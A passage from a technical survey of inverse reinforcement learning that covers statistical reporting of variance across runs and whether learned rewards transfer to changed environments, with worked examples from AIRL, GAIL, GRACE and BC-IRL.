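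LFIRL shares three authors with PIRO, so its experiments are not an independent check on PIRO. ML-IRL has had an independent test, in the PIRO experiments, which used demonstrations from the original experts. It got between 87% and 101% of the expert's return on the five MuJoCo robots. In the same experiments, f-IRL, an earlier method whose own paper had also used those experts, got 244 on Walker2d and −0.7 on HalfCheetah. Either f-IRL needs more than one trajectory or something went wrong when the researchers ran it, and we can't tell which from the published returns.

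## Random variation between runs and how it is reported

Most of the returns in these robot comparisons are averages over five runs. Repeating the experiments with new seeds would change every average and might change how some methods rank. Before trusting a ranking, a reader needs to know how much the results vary between runs and which parts of the experiment the researchers repeated.

### Four sources of variation

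The true return of a policy trained on a learned reward depends on four random steps.

1. The expert produces a set of demonstrations. A different set could lead to a different reward.
2. The reward learner starts with random network weights and trains on random batches of data.
3. A new policy also starts with random weights, and it explores at random while it trains on the finished reward.
4. The researcher scores the policy on a limited number of episodes, which often start in random states.

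Fixing the seed doesn't remove all of this randomness because calculations on graphics cards aren't always deterministic, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*.

The steps are nested. One set of demonstrations can produce several rewards, one reward can train several policies, and one policy can run for many episodes. Suppose a researcher uses D sets of demonstrations, learns R rewards from each set, trains P policies on each reward and runs each policy for E episodes. If the steps vary independently, the variance of the overall average is

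σ_D²/D + σ_R²/(DR) + σ_P²/(DRP) + σ_E²/(DRPE),

where each σ is the standard deviation that one step adds to the score. Training more policies on the same reward shrinks only the last two terms.

The table illustrates how much this matters, using made-up standard deviations of 300 points for the demonstrations, 600 for reward learning, 200 for policy training and 500 for episodes. Each design has ten trained policies, each run for 100 episodes. The standard error is the typical distance between the experiment's average and the average over unlimited repetitions of all four steps.

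| Design | Standard error computed from the ten policies | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, ten policies | 65 | 674 |
| One set of demonstrations, ten rewards, one policy each | 201 | 361 |
| Ten sets of demonstrations, one reward and one policy each | 222 | 222 |

If all ten policies train on one learned reward, their scores agree closely, and the researcher reports an error of 65. But that reward could easily be 600 points better or worse than the algorithm's typical reward, and the ten scores wouldn't show it. Training ten policies this way measures how reliably a policy can learn from that one reward. This is useful to someone who plans to use the reward, but it doesn't show how good the algorithm's next reward will be.

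McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, with ten rewards and five new policies trained on each, makes it possible to separate the two kinds of variation. The spread among policies trained on the same reward comes from policy training, and any additional spread between the rewards' averages comes from reward learning. However, the 50 policies aren't 50 independent results, because each group of five shares a reward. With the made-up numbers and one set of demonstrations, treating them as independent gives a standard error of about 86, but the error from reward learning and the later steps is 192. Averaging the five policies' results for each reward first, then computing the standard error from the ten averages, avoids this mistake.

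Running more episodes can't replace more training runs. *Let's Play Again* (2019) distinguishes variability in a single trained Atari agent's performance from variability between agents trained with different seeds. Running one agent for a thousand episodes can give a precise estimate of its average score, but another seed might still have produced an agent that fails.

### What each statistic answers

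Let x₁, …, xₙ be the scores of n independent runs and x̄ their mean.

| Statistic | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, s | √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1)) | How far does a single run typically fall from the average? |
| Standard error | s/√n | How far is this average likely to be from the average over unlimited runs? |
| 95% confidence interval | x̄ ± t × s/√n, where t depends on n | Which values of the true average are plausible? |
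| Bootstrap interval | Draw n scores from the observed ones with replacement, recompute the statistic, repeat thousands of times and keep the middle 95% of results | The same, for statistics without a simple formula |
| Interquartile mean | Drop the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and average the rest | How well do the middling runs do? |
| Performance profile | For each score τ, plot the share of runs that score above τ | How often does the method reach a given level? |

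The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval means that if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.

Papers print different quantities after the ± sign. Sapora and colleagues give standard deviations, so GRACE's score of 6,085 ± 804 on Ant, with the Qwen3-Coder language model, means that single runs typically fell about 800 points from the average. The same five runs could also be reported with a standard error of about 360 (804/√5) or a 95% interval of ±998 (2.78 standard errors, from the t distribution). *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots 99% intervals, which are wider than 95% intervals for the same data.

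The formula for the interval also varies. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses 1.96 in place of t, which is accurate for large n. With five runs, s is uncertain, and 1.96 makes the interval about 30% too short. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses t, but warns that scores in this field are often skewed and that bootstrap intervals are often more robust. The bootstrap is weaker with few runs because it can only resample observed scores. Three runs allow only ten different resamples, and Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow.

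An average can also hide occasional failures. Suppose eight runs have normalised returns of 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05. The mean is 0.71, although no run scored between 0.10 and 0.80. The interquartile mean, which drops two runs at each end, is 0.88. This describes the successful runs well but leaves out the two failures. A performance profile shows that only 75% of the runs scored above 0.5. The 25% failure rate may be the most important result for someone who will learn a reward once and rely on it.

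### Is GRACE better than GAIL on Ant?

With 200 trajectories, GAIL scored 5,521 ± 674 on Ant, also over five seeds. GRACE's lead is 564 points. The standard error of a difference between two independent averages is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) = √(804²/5 + 674²/5) ≈ 469.

GRACE's lead is only 1.2 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −520 to 1,650 points, so chance could explain all of it. But the methods may not be equally good, since a true advantage of 1,500 points for GRACE would also fit the data.

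A gap of similar size on Humanoid is much better evidence. GAIL scored 6,521 ± 337 there, 600 points more than the same version of GRACE, which scored 5,921 ± 301. The standard error of the lead is about 202, and its 95% interval runs from about 130 to 1,070. The separate intervals overlap, at 6,103 to 6,939 for GAIL and 5,547 to 6,295 for GRACE, but this does not show that chance could explain the gap. Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference itself when separate intervals overlap.

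Researchers can estimate in advance how many runs a comparison needs. This is called power analysis, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applies it to comparisons of two reinforcement learning algorithms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/Δ)²

runs. For a difference of 564 and a standard deviation of about 742, the average of the two methods' variances, this comes to 28 runs per method. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many. (*What Broke & Why* (2026) gets 16 seeds for a difference of one standard deviation in language-model training, in line with this formula.)

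Sapora and colleagues describe the runs in the Ant comparison only as different seeds, so it is unclear whether each seed repeated the language model's search for a reward or only the policy training. If all five policies trained on one reward, the figure of 804 does not measure how much GRACE's rewards vary.

The MuJoCo results also allow 24 comparisons, because two versions of GRACE can each be compared with three baselines on four robots. Even if no method were better than any other, we would expect about one of the 24 differences to be significant at the 5% level by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

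### One algorithm that looked like two

Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) that an average of five runs can be misleading. They ran TRPO, a standard algorithm for training policies, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a significance test gave p = 0.0016. A reader who didn't know that both curves came from the same algorithm would have concluded that one algorithm was better.

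The p-value exaggerates how surprising this result is. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of those splits would normally give p < 0.05. An earlier study, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), examined whether such a split was possible. The experiment therefore shows that five runs can mislead, but it does not measure how often they do.

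Henderson and colleagues also criticised papers that ran many seeds and reported only the best results. With five runs from a normal distribution, the best is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting only the best of five runs would raise GRACE's score on Ant by about 935 points, more than its lead over GAIL.

The choice of implementation also affected results. Three implementations of TRPO with the same network and settings had mean returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, with standard errors of 140, 317 and 256. DERAIL later found similar differences between implementations of GAIL and AIRL. Running more seeds can't correct this, since every run of a faulty implementation has the same fault.

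### Comparisons with only a few runs

Four years later, Agarwal and colleagues studied how far conclusions from a few runs can be trusted. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples of runs and recomputed the median score across games. Published medians, mostly from 5 to 20 runs, had often been far too high or too low. They estimated that reducing the median's uncertainty to an acceptable level takes 50 to 100 runs, which is more than is practical for most projects.

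"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" gets more information from a small number of runs by pooling the scores from all tasks, reporting the interquartile mean and computing a stratified bootstrap interval, which resamples the runs separately within each task. On the Atari games, these intervals were reliable with as few as ten runs per game, and detecting a given improvement took far fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median.

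Pooling scores across tasks helps less in reward learning because there are fewer scores to pool. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, while five runs on each of four robots give 20, of which the interquartile mean averages only ten. The stratified bootstrap also treats the tasks as fixed, so its interval accounts for variation between runs on the same four robots but does not indicate how the method would do on a fifth.

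The Atari study also showed that the scoring rule can change which algorithm looks better. CURL had appeared to beat another algorithm, DER, but the CURL results used the highest score reached during training instead of the final one. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far better than those published for CURL.

They found similar problems in continuous control. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. All of these reinforcement learning algorithms received the true reward. Reward learning adds another random stage, so there is no reason to expect comparisons of reward learning methods to need fewer runs.

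### When design choices matter more than seeds

Results in adversarial imitation, the family of methods that includes GAIL and AIRL, vary with design choices as well as seeds. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents on ten continuous control tasks. They mostly chose settings at random to see the effect of each choice across many combinations of the others.

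Some details that papers rarely discuss had large effects. Rescaling the observations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often changed performance more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm did, and it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Choices also interacted, since discriminators without certain forms of regularisation (restrictions that prevent overfitting) did much better with very low learning rates. An experiment with a fixed learning rate could therefore have overstated the benefit of regularisation if that rate was too high for the unregularised discriminators.

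The study also supports DERAIL's finding about termination bias. The always-positive reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives on robots whose episodes end early after a fall. This advantage disappeared once the researchers added an absorbing state, which suggests that much of it came from the bias towards long episodes.

The best reward formula also depended on who gave the demonstrations. The AIRL formula, log D − log(1 − D), did best with demonstrations from trained policies, and −log(1 − D) did best with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suggest that the formulas' implicit objectives explain this. The AIRL formula can penalise a policy without limit for visiting a state that the expert never visits, while the penalty under −log(1 − D) is bounded. People pause and vary their speed, which a policy may be unable to match exactly, so a bounded penalty may be safer.

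The evidence for this is limited to two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. The people could stop when they considered the task finished, while the agent always had to continue for 200 steps, so the difference may come partly from the set-up. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that rankings based on simulated experts apply to human experts. The more recent MuJoCo tests of PIRO, BiCQL-ML and DistIRL also use demonstrations from trained policies.

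For each design choice, Orsini and colleagues report the 95th percentile of scores over random settings of everything else, rather than an average over seeds. This is roughly the score a researcher could expect after trying 13 settings and keeping the best. A method that works only after careful tuning can therefore score well. The study measures only the policies' true returns during training, so it doesn't show which choices produce the most accurate rewards.

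### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on reinforcement learning still finds that a few runs often can't show which method is better. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Three seeds were not enough to rank the methods. The researchers used ten seeds for their main results, and the interval was then about ±5% on the easiest tasks but still ±30% on the hardest.

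Other researchers have adopted Agarwal and colleagues' methods. *CIG* (2026), for example, reports interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals and calls this the community-accepted way to assess significance. But it uses five seeds, whereas those intervals proved reliable on Atari with ten.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) is a more careful example. The researchers run every method with the same 50 seeds and pair the runs by seed. They then compute a bootstrap interval from the 50 differences between paired scores. Pairing removes variation that affects both methods equally. In reward learning, researchers could give every method the same sets of demonstrations, so that an unusually informative set wouldn't favour one of them.

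The same paper shows that when training stops can affect the results. Near the end of training, the returns of two of its neural-network agents still fluctuated between checkpoints, typically with a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points, while those of its main method varied by at most 0.6. Scoring only the last checkpoint made the neural-network agents' results more spread out.

Some researchers add runs until a result looks convincing, which makes false discoveries more likely because each look at the data is another chance for a lucky result. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers a sequential test that lets researchers check results as they come in and decide whether to continue, without raising the error rate. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods. It compares two finished policies, so its trials are evaluation episodes. Comparing two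 reward-learning algorithms this way would require each trial to be a complete run, from the demonstrations to the final score.

### What reward-learning papers report

Reward-learning papers tend to use more repetitions on small tasks than on robots. Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random grids, Kim and colleagues used 20 maps, and Rusu and colleagues ran each Objectworld condition 16 times. PIRO, GRACE and DistIRL each had five runs on the MuJoCo robots, probably because training on them takes more compute. As a result, the evidence is weakest on the tasks researchers most often use to claim progress. PIRO's lead over ML-IRL on these robots, for example, is 1% to 18%, and five runs are often too few to distinguish a lead of that size from chance.

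Reporting can also vary within a paper. Sapora and colleagues give standard deviations over five seeds for MuJoCo and show learning curves for the reward search over three seeds. They give no measure of spread for the BabyAI success rates, so a reader can't tell how much those rates would change in another run.

Park reports "42 random seeds" for BiCQL-ML but doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether this means 42 runs or one run with seed 42. With four methods, four robots and two amounts of data, 42 runs of each experiment would total 1,344 runs, which is possible on a machine with one graphics card but would take a long time.

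The spread that the BiCQL-ML paper reports doesn't show how much the method varies between runs. The paper describes it as the standard deviation over 10 evaluation episodes (elsewhere it mentions 100), so it reflects differences between episodes. Even if there were 42 runs, they might all have trained policies on the same learned reward. It is safest to treat the variation in BiCQL-ML's reward learning as unknown.

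### A minimal reporting standard

Most of these problems would be easy to spot if papers reported the following.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The numbers of demonstration sets, rewards per set, policies per reward and episodes per policy | Shows which sources of variation the error covers |
| At least ten complete runs per method, each with a newly learned reward, or an explicit statement that the comparison is preliminary | Extra policies or episodes can't reveal variation in reward learning, and intervals from three to five runs are often too wide or unreliable |
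| The score of every run | Reveals occasional failures and lets readers compute any other statistic |
| The mean, the standard deviation and a 95% interval, each labelled | A bare ± can mean several things |
| An interval for the difference between methods, preferably with shared demonstration sets | Overlapping separate intervals don't settle whether chance explains a difference |
| The scoring rule and the number of runs, both chosen in advance | Picking the best run or checkpoint inflates scores, and so does stopping when a result looks good |
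| The code version, and the number of settings tried for each method | Differences in code or tuning can be larger than differences between algorithms |
| Whether the demonstrations came from people or trained policies | The best method can depend on the source |

Requiring complete runs adds the most computation, because each one repeats both the reward learning and the policy training. If researchers have enough compute to train only ten policies, they should usually train each on a different learned reward. The other requirements add little computation, and publishing the score of every run would also let later researchers combine results from several papers.

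## Whether a learned reward still works in a changed environment

People often learn a reward rather than a policy because they expect the reward to stay valid when the environment changes. More runs in the original environment make a score more precise but don't test this expectation, because a policy that merely copies the expert can also do well there. The test is to train a new policy on the learned reward in a changed environment and measure its return under the true reward.

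### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| New start states or goals | A robot arm has to reach points outside the demonstrated area | The reward is arbitrary where the learner had no data |
| New layout | A wall in a maze moves | The reward favours the old route |
| New dynamics | Wind starts to blow during a landing | Shaping that used to cancel no longer does |
| New body | A four-legged robot loses the use of two legs | The same, and old actions may have new effects |

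Moving a wall also changes the dynamics, because it changes where the agent can move from each position. New start states don't change the dynamics, so shaping stays harmless. If the agent fails from new start states, either the reward is wrong in states the learner had little data on, as in DERAIL's InitShift task, or training failed. Demonstrations that cover those states would help correct the reward, but no number of demonstrations from the old environment can reveal shaping that doesn't affect optimal behavior under the old dynamics.

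Suppose an agent in the middle of a corridor gets a reward of −0.5 per step until it reaches a goal at the right-hand end. An action's advantage is how much the total reward changes if the agent takes that action and then acts optimally, compared with acting optimally from the start. Stepping right has an advantage of 0 because it is optimal, and stepping left has an advantage of −1 because it adds two steps to the trip. A learner can explain the expert perfectly by using these advantages as the reward, with 0 for "right" and −1 for "left".

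If the goal moves to the left-hand end, an agent trained on this reward still walks right and then pushes against the wall without penalty. A reward for being at the goal would lead it left, but only if the state includes the goal's position. A reward tied to the old position would also lead the agent right.

### When a state-only reward is enough

To prevent this failure, Fu and colleagues let AIRL's learned reward g depend only on the state, so it can't reward "right" more than "left" in the same state. They argue that, under certain conditions, AIRL then recovers the true reward up to a constant.

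At the optimum of adversarial training, AIRL's function f equals the expert's advantage. If the true reward is r(s), and each action leads to a certain next state s′, this means that

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Let Δ = h − V be the error in h. Rearranging gives

γΔ(s′) = Δ(s) − (g(s) − r(s)).

The right-hand side depends only on s, so if the agent can go from s to either x or y, Δ must be the same in x and y. Fu and colleagues call such states linked, along with any states connected by a chain of links. Their decomposability condition requires all states to be linked. Δ is then a constant c, and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal under any dynamics, as long as episodes can't end early.

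*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* examines the premises and shows that the argument needs all of them.

**The true reward depends only on the state.** The MuJoCo robots break this rule slightly, because their rewards include a penalty for large forces.

**The learned reward depends only on the state.** Fu and colleagues give an example in which an agent in state S visits either A or B and then returns. Each visit to A earns 1 and each visit to B earns −1. A reward that depends on actions can instead give 1 for action a, which leads to A, and −1 for action b, which leads to B. If the two actions swap effects, an agent trained on this action-based reward still chooses a, which now leads to B.

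**All states are linked.** Suppose the grid were coloured like a chessboard and the drone had to move to a neighbouring cell at every step. Each cell would lead only to cells of the other colour, so no black cell would be linked to a white one. With γ = 0.9, a learned reward could then add 1 in every black cell and −0.9 in every white cell. These additions have the same discounted total on every trajectory from a given start, so they can't be detected from the demonstrations. But a new drone that can hover would get 1.9 more per step over a black cell than over an equally good white one. The landing action in the actual task prevents this because it lets the drone either stay on the same colour or change colour.

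**One assumption is that the dynamics are deterministic.** Without it, different rewards can predict the same behaviour even if they depend only on the state and all states are linked. Suppose there are three states, x, y and z, and that from each of them one action leads to y and another leads to x or z with equal probability. The true reward is 1 in x and 0 elsewhere. A reward of 1 in z and 0 elsewhere predicts exactly the same behaviour, because an expert that takes the second action could be trying to reach either x or z.

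This last example also contradicts a more general theorem in Fu and colleagues' paper, which doesn't require deterministic dynamics. The proof assumes all possible next states must have the same potential, but only the average potential after each action has to be the same. *f-IRL* (2020) bases its guarantee on that theorem, so the guarantee has the same gap. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports that some environments satisfy decomposability but don't yield a transferable reward, and it proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead.

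Neural networks rarely reach the exact optimum in training. Fu and colleagues note that the reward can "forget" the signal it gave to earlier policies, which makes the final reward hard to learn from. They reduce this problem by also training the discriminator on data from the previous 20 rounds.

When these conditions hold, any method, including maximum-likelihood IRL, has the same guarantee if it finds a state-only reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. The guarantee comes from the dynamics and from restricting the reward to depend only on state, not from adversarial training.

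### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL's transfer in 2017, starting with random tasks that had 16 states and 4 actions. The version with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and a policy optimised for it was optimal under new random dynamics. The version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than random under the new dynamics.

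The argument above doesn't cover these tasks, because they were not deterministic. A false reward would go unnoticed in them only if, in each of the 16 states, all four actions led to the same average potential. That gives 48 equations for 16 potentials, and with random dynamics normally only a constant potential satisfies them.

In the 2017 continuous maze experiment, the wall moved so that the agent had to pass it on the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. But when Gleave and colleagues later retested AIRL in a similar maze, the state-only reward produced poor policies whether or not the wall had moved. The 2017 result therefore doesn't show that AIRL reliably learns a transferable reward, even on this simple task.

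The other continuous test changed the robot's body. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged Ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward learned to turn the robot and crawl with its hind legs. Its mean return over five runs was 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy trained with GAIL on the original robot got −58.8.

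Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, AIRL's return was 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward. The drop was much smaller on the other three tasks.

Evidence for maximum-likelihood IRL is thinner here, since PIRO's wind test came without a success rate.

### Rewards that fit only the demonstrations

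A reward can also fail when the agent starts somewhere new, even if the dynamics stay the same. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that maximum-entropy methods, including AIRL and f-IRL, overfit the demonstrations. The learned reward can be high along the expert's paths but give little guidance to an agent that starts elsewhere.

Their method, BC-IRL, changes how the learner updates the reward. It first takes a policy step on the current reward, so the new policy parameters θ depend on the reward parameters ψ. It then adjusts ψ to reduce

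E[(π_θ(ψ)(s) − a)²],

the average squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's action a in the demonstrated states. In other words, it looks for a reward that makes the policy more like the expert when the policy trains on it. The policy explores during training, so the reward has to be useful beyond the expert's paths.

Szot and colleagues first tested transfer on a point that moves towards the centre of a plane, with four demonstrations and three seeds. After learning each reward, they trained new policies on it for 5 million steps. The table shows the mean final distance from the goal.

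| Method | Original start states | New start states |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 | 1.04 |

The averages for AIRL and exact maximum-entropy IRL are misleading because each probably includes one failed run out of three. The paper reports AIRL's result, 0.53 ± 0.78, as a mean and standard error. But three non-negative numbers with a mean of 0.53 can't have a standard error above 0.53, so the 0.78 is probably a standard deviation. If so, one run ended about 1.4 from the goal and the other two were within about 0.2. The result for exact maximum-entropy IRL, 0.36 ± 0.62, similarly suggests one failure and two near-perfect runs. Only f-IRL, at 1.04 ± 0.15, seems to have failed consistently.

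Some of the failures also reflect slow learning. After 15 million steps, policies trained on AIRL's reward ended 0.08 from the goal. All the demonstrations lead to the goal, so the ridges meet there, and an agent that explores for long enough can find it. The reward guided new policies poorly, but its highest values were close to the goal.

The next test used a simulated Fetch robot arm, with 100 demonstrations and three seeds. The demonstrated goals lay in a cube with 0.2-metre sides, and the test goals came from larger cubes containing it. The table compares the success rates of new policies trained on the learned rewards with those of the old policies used without further training.

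| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL, new policy | AIRL, new policy | AIRL, old policy | GAIL, old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 89% | 88% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 57% | 58% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 38% | 37% |

With the 0.4-metre cube, only an eighth of the goals were in the demonstrated area, but training a new policy on AIRL's reward worked much better than reusing AIRL's old policy. With the largest cube, the new policy did no better than the old one. BC-IRL did much better than AIRL on the largest cube, although its standard deviation was 16 percentage points.

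The claim that maximum-entropy rewards overfit is therefore plausible, but how well it holds depends on the distance from the demonstrations and the length of training. The robot and its dynamics also stay the same in these experiments, so the results don't show whether BC-IRL's rewards would work after a change like the one made to the ant.

### What one environment leaves open

If the true reward depends on actions, a state-only reward may be unable to represent it. But if the learner allows any reward r(s,a), data from one environment can't determine which reward will transfer.

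The shaped reward that failed when the exit from s1 jammed had a potential of −10 in s1, but a potential of −10k fits the demonstrations equally well for any number k. Once the exit jams, the agent gets 10k for choosing s0 and 1 + k for choosing s1, so it wrongly chooses s0 if k is above 1/9.

The error can be as large as the maximum distance between two rewards. If one reward has a very large positive k and another has a very large negative k, the shaping dominates both. They are then almost opposites in the jammed environment, and their STARC distance there is close to the maximum. By the triangle inequality, at least one of them must be nearly half the maximum distance from the true reward, or more.

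A wrong assumption about the expert can have the same effect even if the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild mistakes in an IRL method's model of the expert, such as a wrong discount, can lead to very large errors in the reward.

The two-state task shows why. With k = 1, the agent avoids s1 only if its discount is below 0.8, but with k above 10, a discount of 0.89 instead of 0.9 is enough to make it avoid s1. A smaller error in the discount would need a larger k to cause the same failure, but the demonstrations don't limit k.

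This is a worst case over all the rewards that fit. An algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards may never return one with a huge k, but the theory then gives no guarantee, and the outcome depends on whether that bias happens to suit the task.

### Learning from experts in several environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can settle the question, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a condition that researchers can check on a finite task. For two experts with the same reward but different dynamics P⁰ and P¹, the condition is

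rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. Each matrix has a row for every state and action and a column for every state. E turns a potential Φ into Φ(s), and P turns it into the expected Φ of the next state. The columns of E − γP therefore generate every shaping change that stays hidden in that environment. The sign is reversed, but this makes no difference.

Here are the two matrices for the two-state task, with γ = 0.9 and the jammed exit as the second environment.

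| State and choice | Original, Φ(s0) | Original, Φ(s1) | Jammed, Φ(s0) | Jammed, Φ(s1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In s0, choose s0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| In s0, choose s1 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| In s1, choose s0 | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| In s1, choose s1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The rank is the number of independent columns. The two original columns are independent, and subtracting them from the jammed columns leaves 0.9 and −0.9 in the third row and zeros elsewhere, so the jammed environment adds only one more. The rank is therefore 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1, and the condition holds. A rank of 4 is impossible because adding a constant to the reward is undetectable in every environment. A rank of 3 means that no other change to the reward is undetectable in both environments.

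The experts' behaviour confirms this. In the jammed state, both actions lead to the same place, so a noisy expert with α = 1 chooses s1 about 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward with k = 1, it would choose s0 more than 99.9% of the time. A few demonstrations would be enough to reject that reward.

The 2022 paper checked the condition on 100 random tasks with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35 every time, as the condition requires. The condition also held on a grid of 100 cells, where the environments differed in how often a random jump replaced the agent's move.

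Experts who differed only in their discount were also enough on the same grid. In the original two-state task, suppose the same reward change is hidden under two discounts, γ₁ and γ₂, with potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂. Each state can follow itself or the other, so Φ₁ − Φ₂ and γ₁Φ₁ − γ₂Φ₂ must both be constant. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ, the potentials must also be constant.

### When two environments are too similar

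The rank condition assumes that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even when the condition holds, a learned reward that nearly fits both experts can be completely wrong.

In one example, there are two states and two actions, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is always state 0 with probability 0.75. In the second, this probability is 0.25, but action 0 raises it by β when the agent is in state 0. If β is 0, actions have no effect, so the experts act at random and their behavior gives no information about the reward. For any β above 0, the rank is 3 and the condition holds.

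With β = 0.01, the second expert chooses action 1 in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, and would choose it about 49.8% of the time if the reward were reversed. We would need about 50,000 observations to reduce the standard error to half this gap.

Suppose the learner returns the reversed reward. In a new environment, the agent can either stay in state 0 or move to state 1 and remain there for good. An agent trained on the reversed reward leaves state 0 only about 4% of the time. If episodes start in either state with equal probability, it loses 4.81 of a possible 16.2, counting the entropy bonus. (The paper's formula places the choice in state 1, but its figure of 4.81 matches a choice in state 0.)

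Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how much the hidden changes differ between environments. In these small examples, each environment hides one direction of change, apart from the constants that all environments hide. The rank condition checks only that the angle between the two environments' directions isn't zero. That angle is about 32° for the original and jammed environments, but only 0.4° in the example with β = 0.01.

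A learned reward has two proven transfer guarantees when the experts are nearly optimal under it. If there are at least two experts in sufficiently different environments, the reward transfers with limited loss to any dynamics. If there is only one expert, the guarantee covers dynamics that are close enough to the original. Success after a small change is therefore weak evidence that the reward would still work after a large one.

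If an experimenter can choose the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations, some are more useful than others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robotics lab, where changing an object's mass or friction may be easy but each demonstration requires a skilled operator. The paper's algorithm first requests demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn. Once its estimate of the reward is good enough, it requests demonstrations under the dynamics that should reveal the most about what is still uncertain.

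The method's largest loss across all the available dynamics provably falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many sets of dynamics there are. For dynamics outside the available set, an error may remain that more demonstrations can't remove. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that is linear in known features, and an expert whose noise level is known. If the assumed noise level is wrong, the guarantee includes an additional error.

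### What a test in one changed environment can show

A reward that passes one transfer test may fail another. In the two-state task, the shaped reward with k = −1 passes the test with the jammed exit. Now suppose that s0 jams instead, so an agent can leave s1 but not s0. The learned reward gives 10 per step for choosing s1 while stuck in s0, but 0 for choosing it in s1. An agent that starts in s1 will therefore move to s0, and its true return is 9 instead of 10.

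To interpret a result in a changed environment, we need the two comparisons that PIRO's wind test lacked, and a third.

| Comparison | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The old policy, used unchanged | The change was too small to matter |
| A new policy trained on the true reward in the changed environment | The task has become too hard for the training algorithm |
| A new policy trained on the learned reward in the original environment | The reward was already hard to learn from before the change |

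In the ant experiment, the policy trained on AIRL's reward scores (130.3 + 58.8)/(315.5 + 58.8), or about 0.5, on a scale where GAIL's old policy scores 0 and the policy trained on the true reward scores 1. This score is more informative than the raw return of 130.3, but it is uncertain because it comes from only five runs, without a measure of spread.

The change should also match the suspected fault. New start states can reveal overfitting but not reward shaping. Changing what the actions do can reveal that a reward favors copying the expert, but only if the old actions become bad choices. On small tasks, an evaluator can calculate the exact regret under hundreds of dynamics and report the worst case. On robots, each change requires new training runs, so researchers can usually test only a few changes and should choose them before seeing any results.
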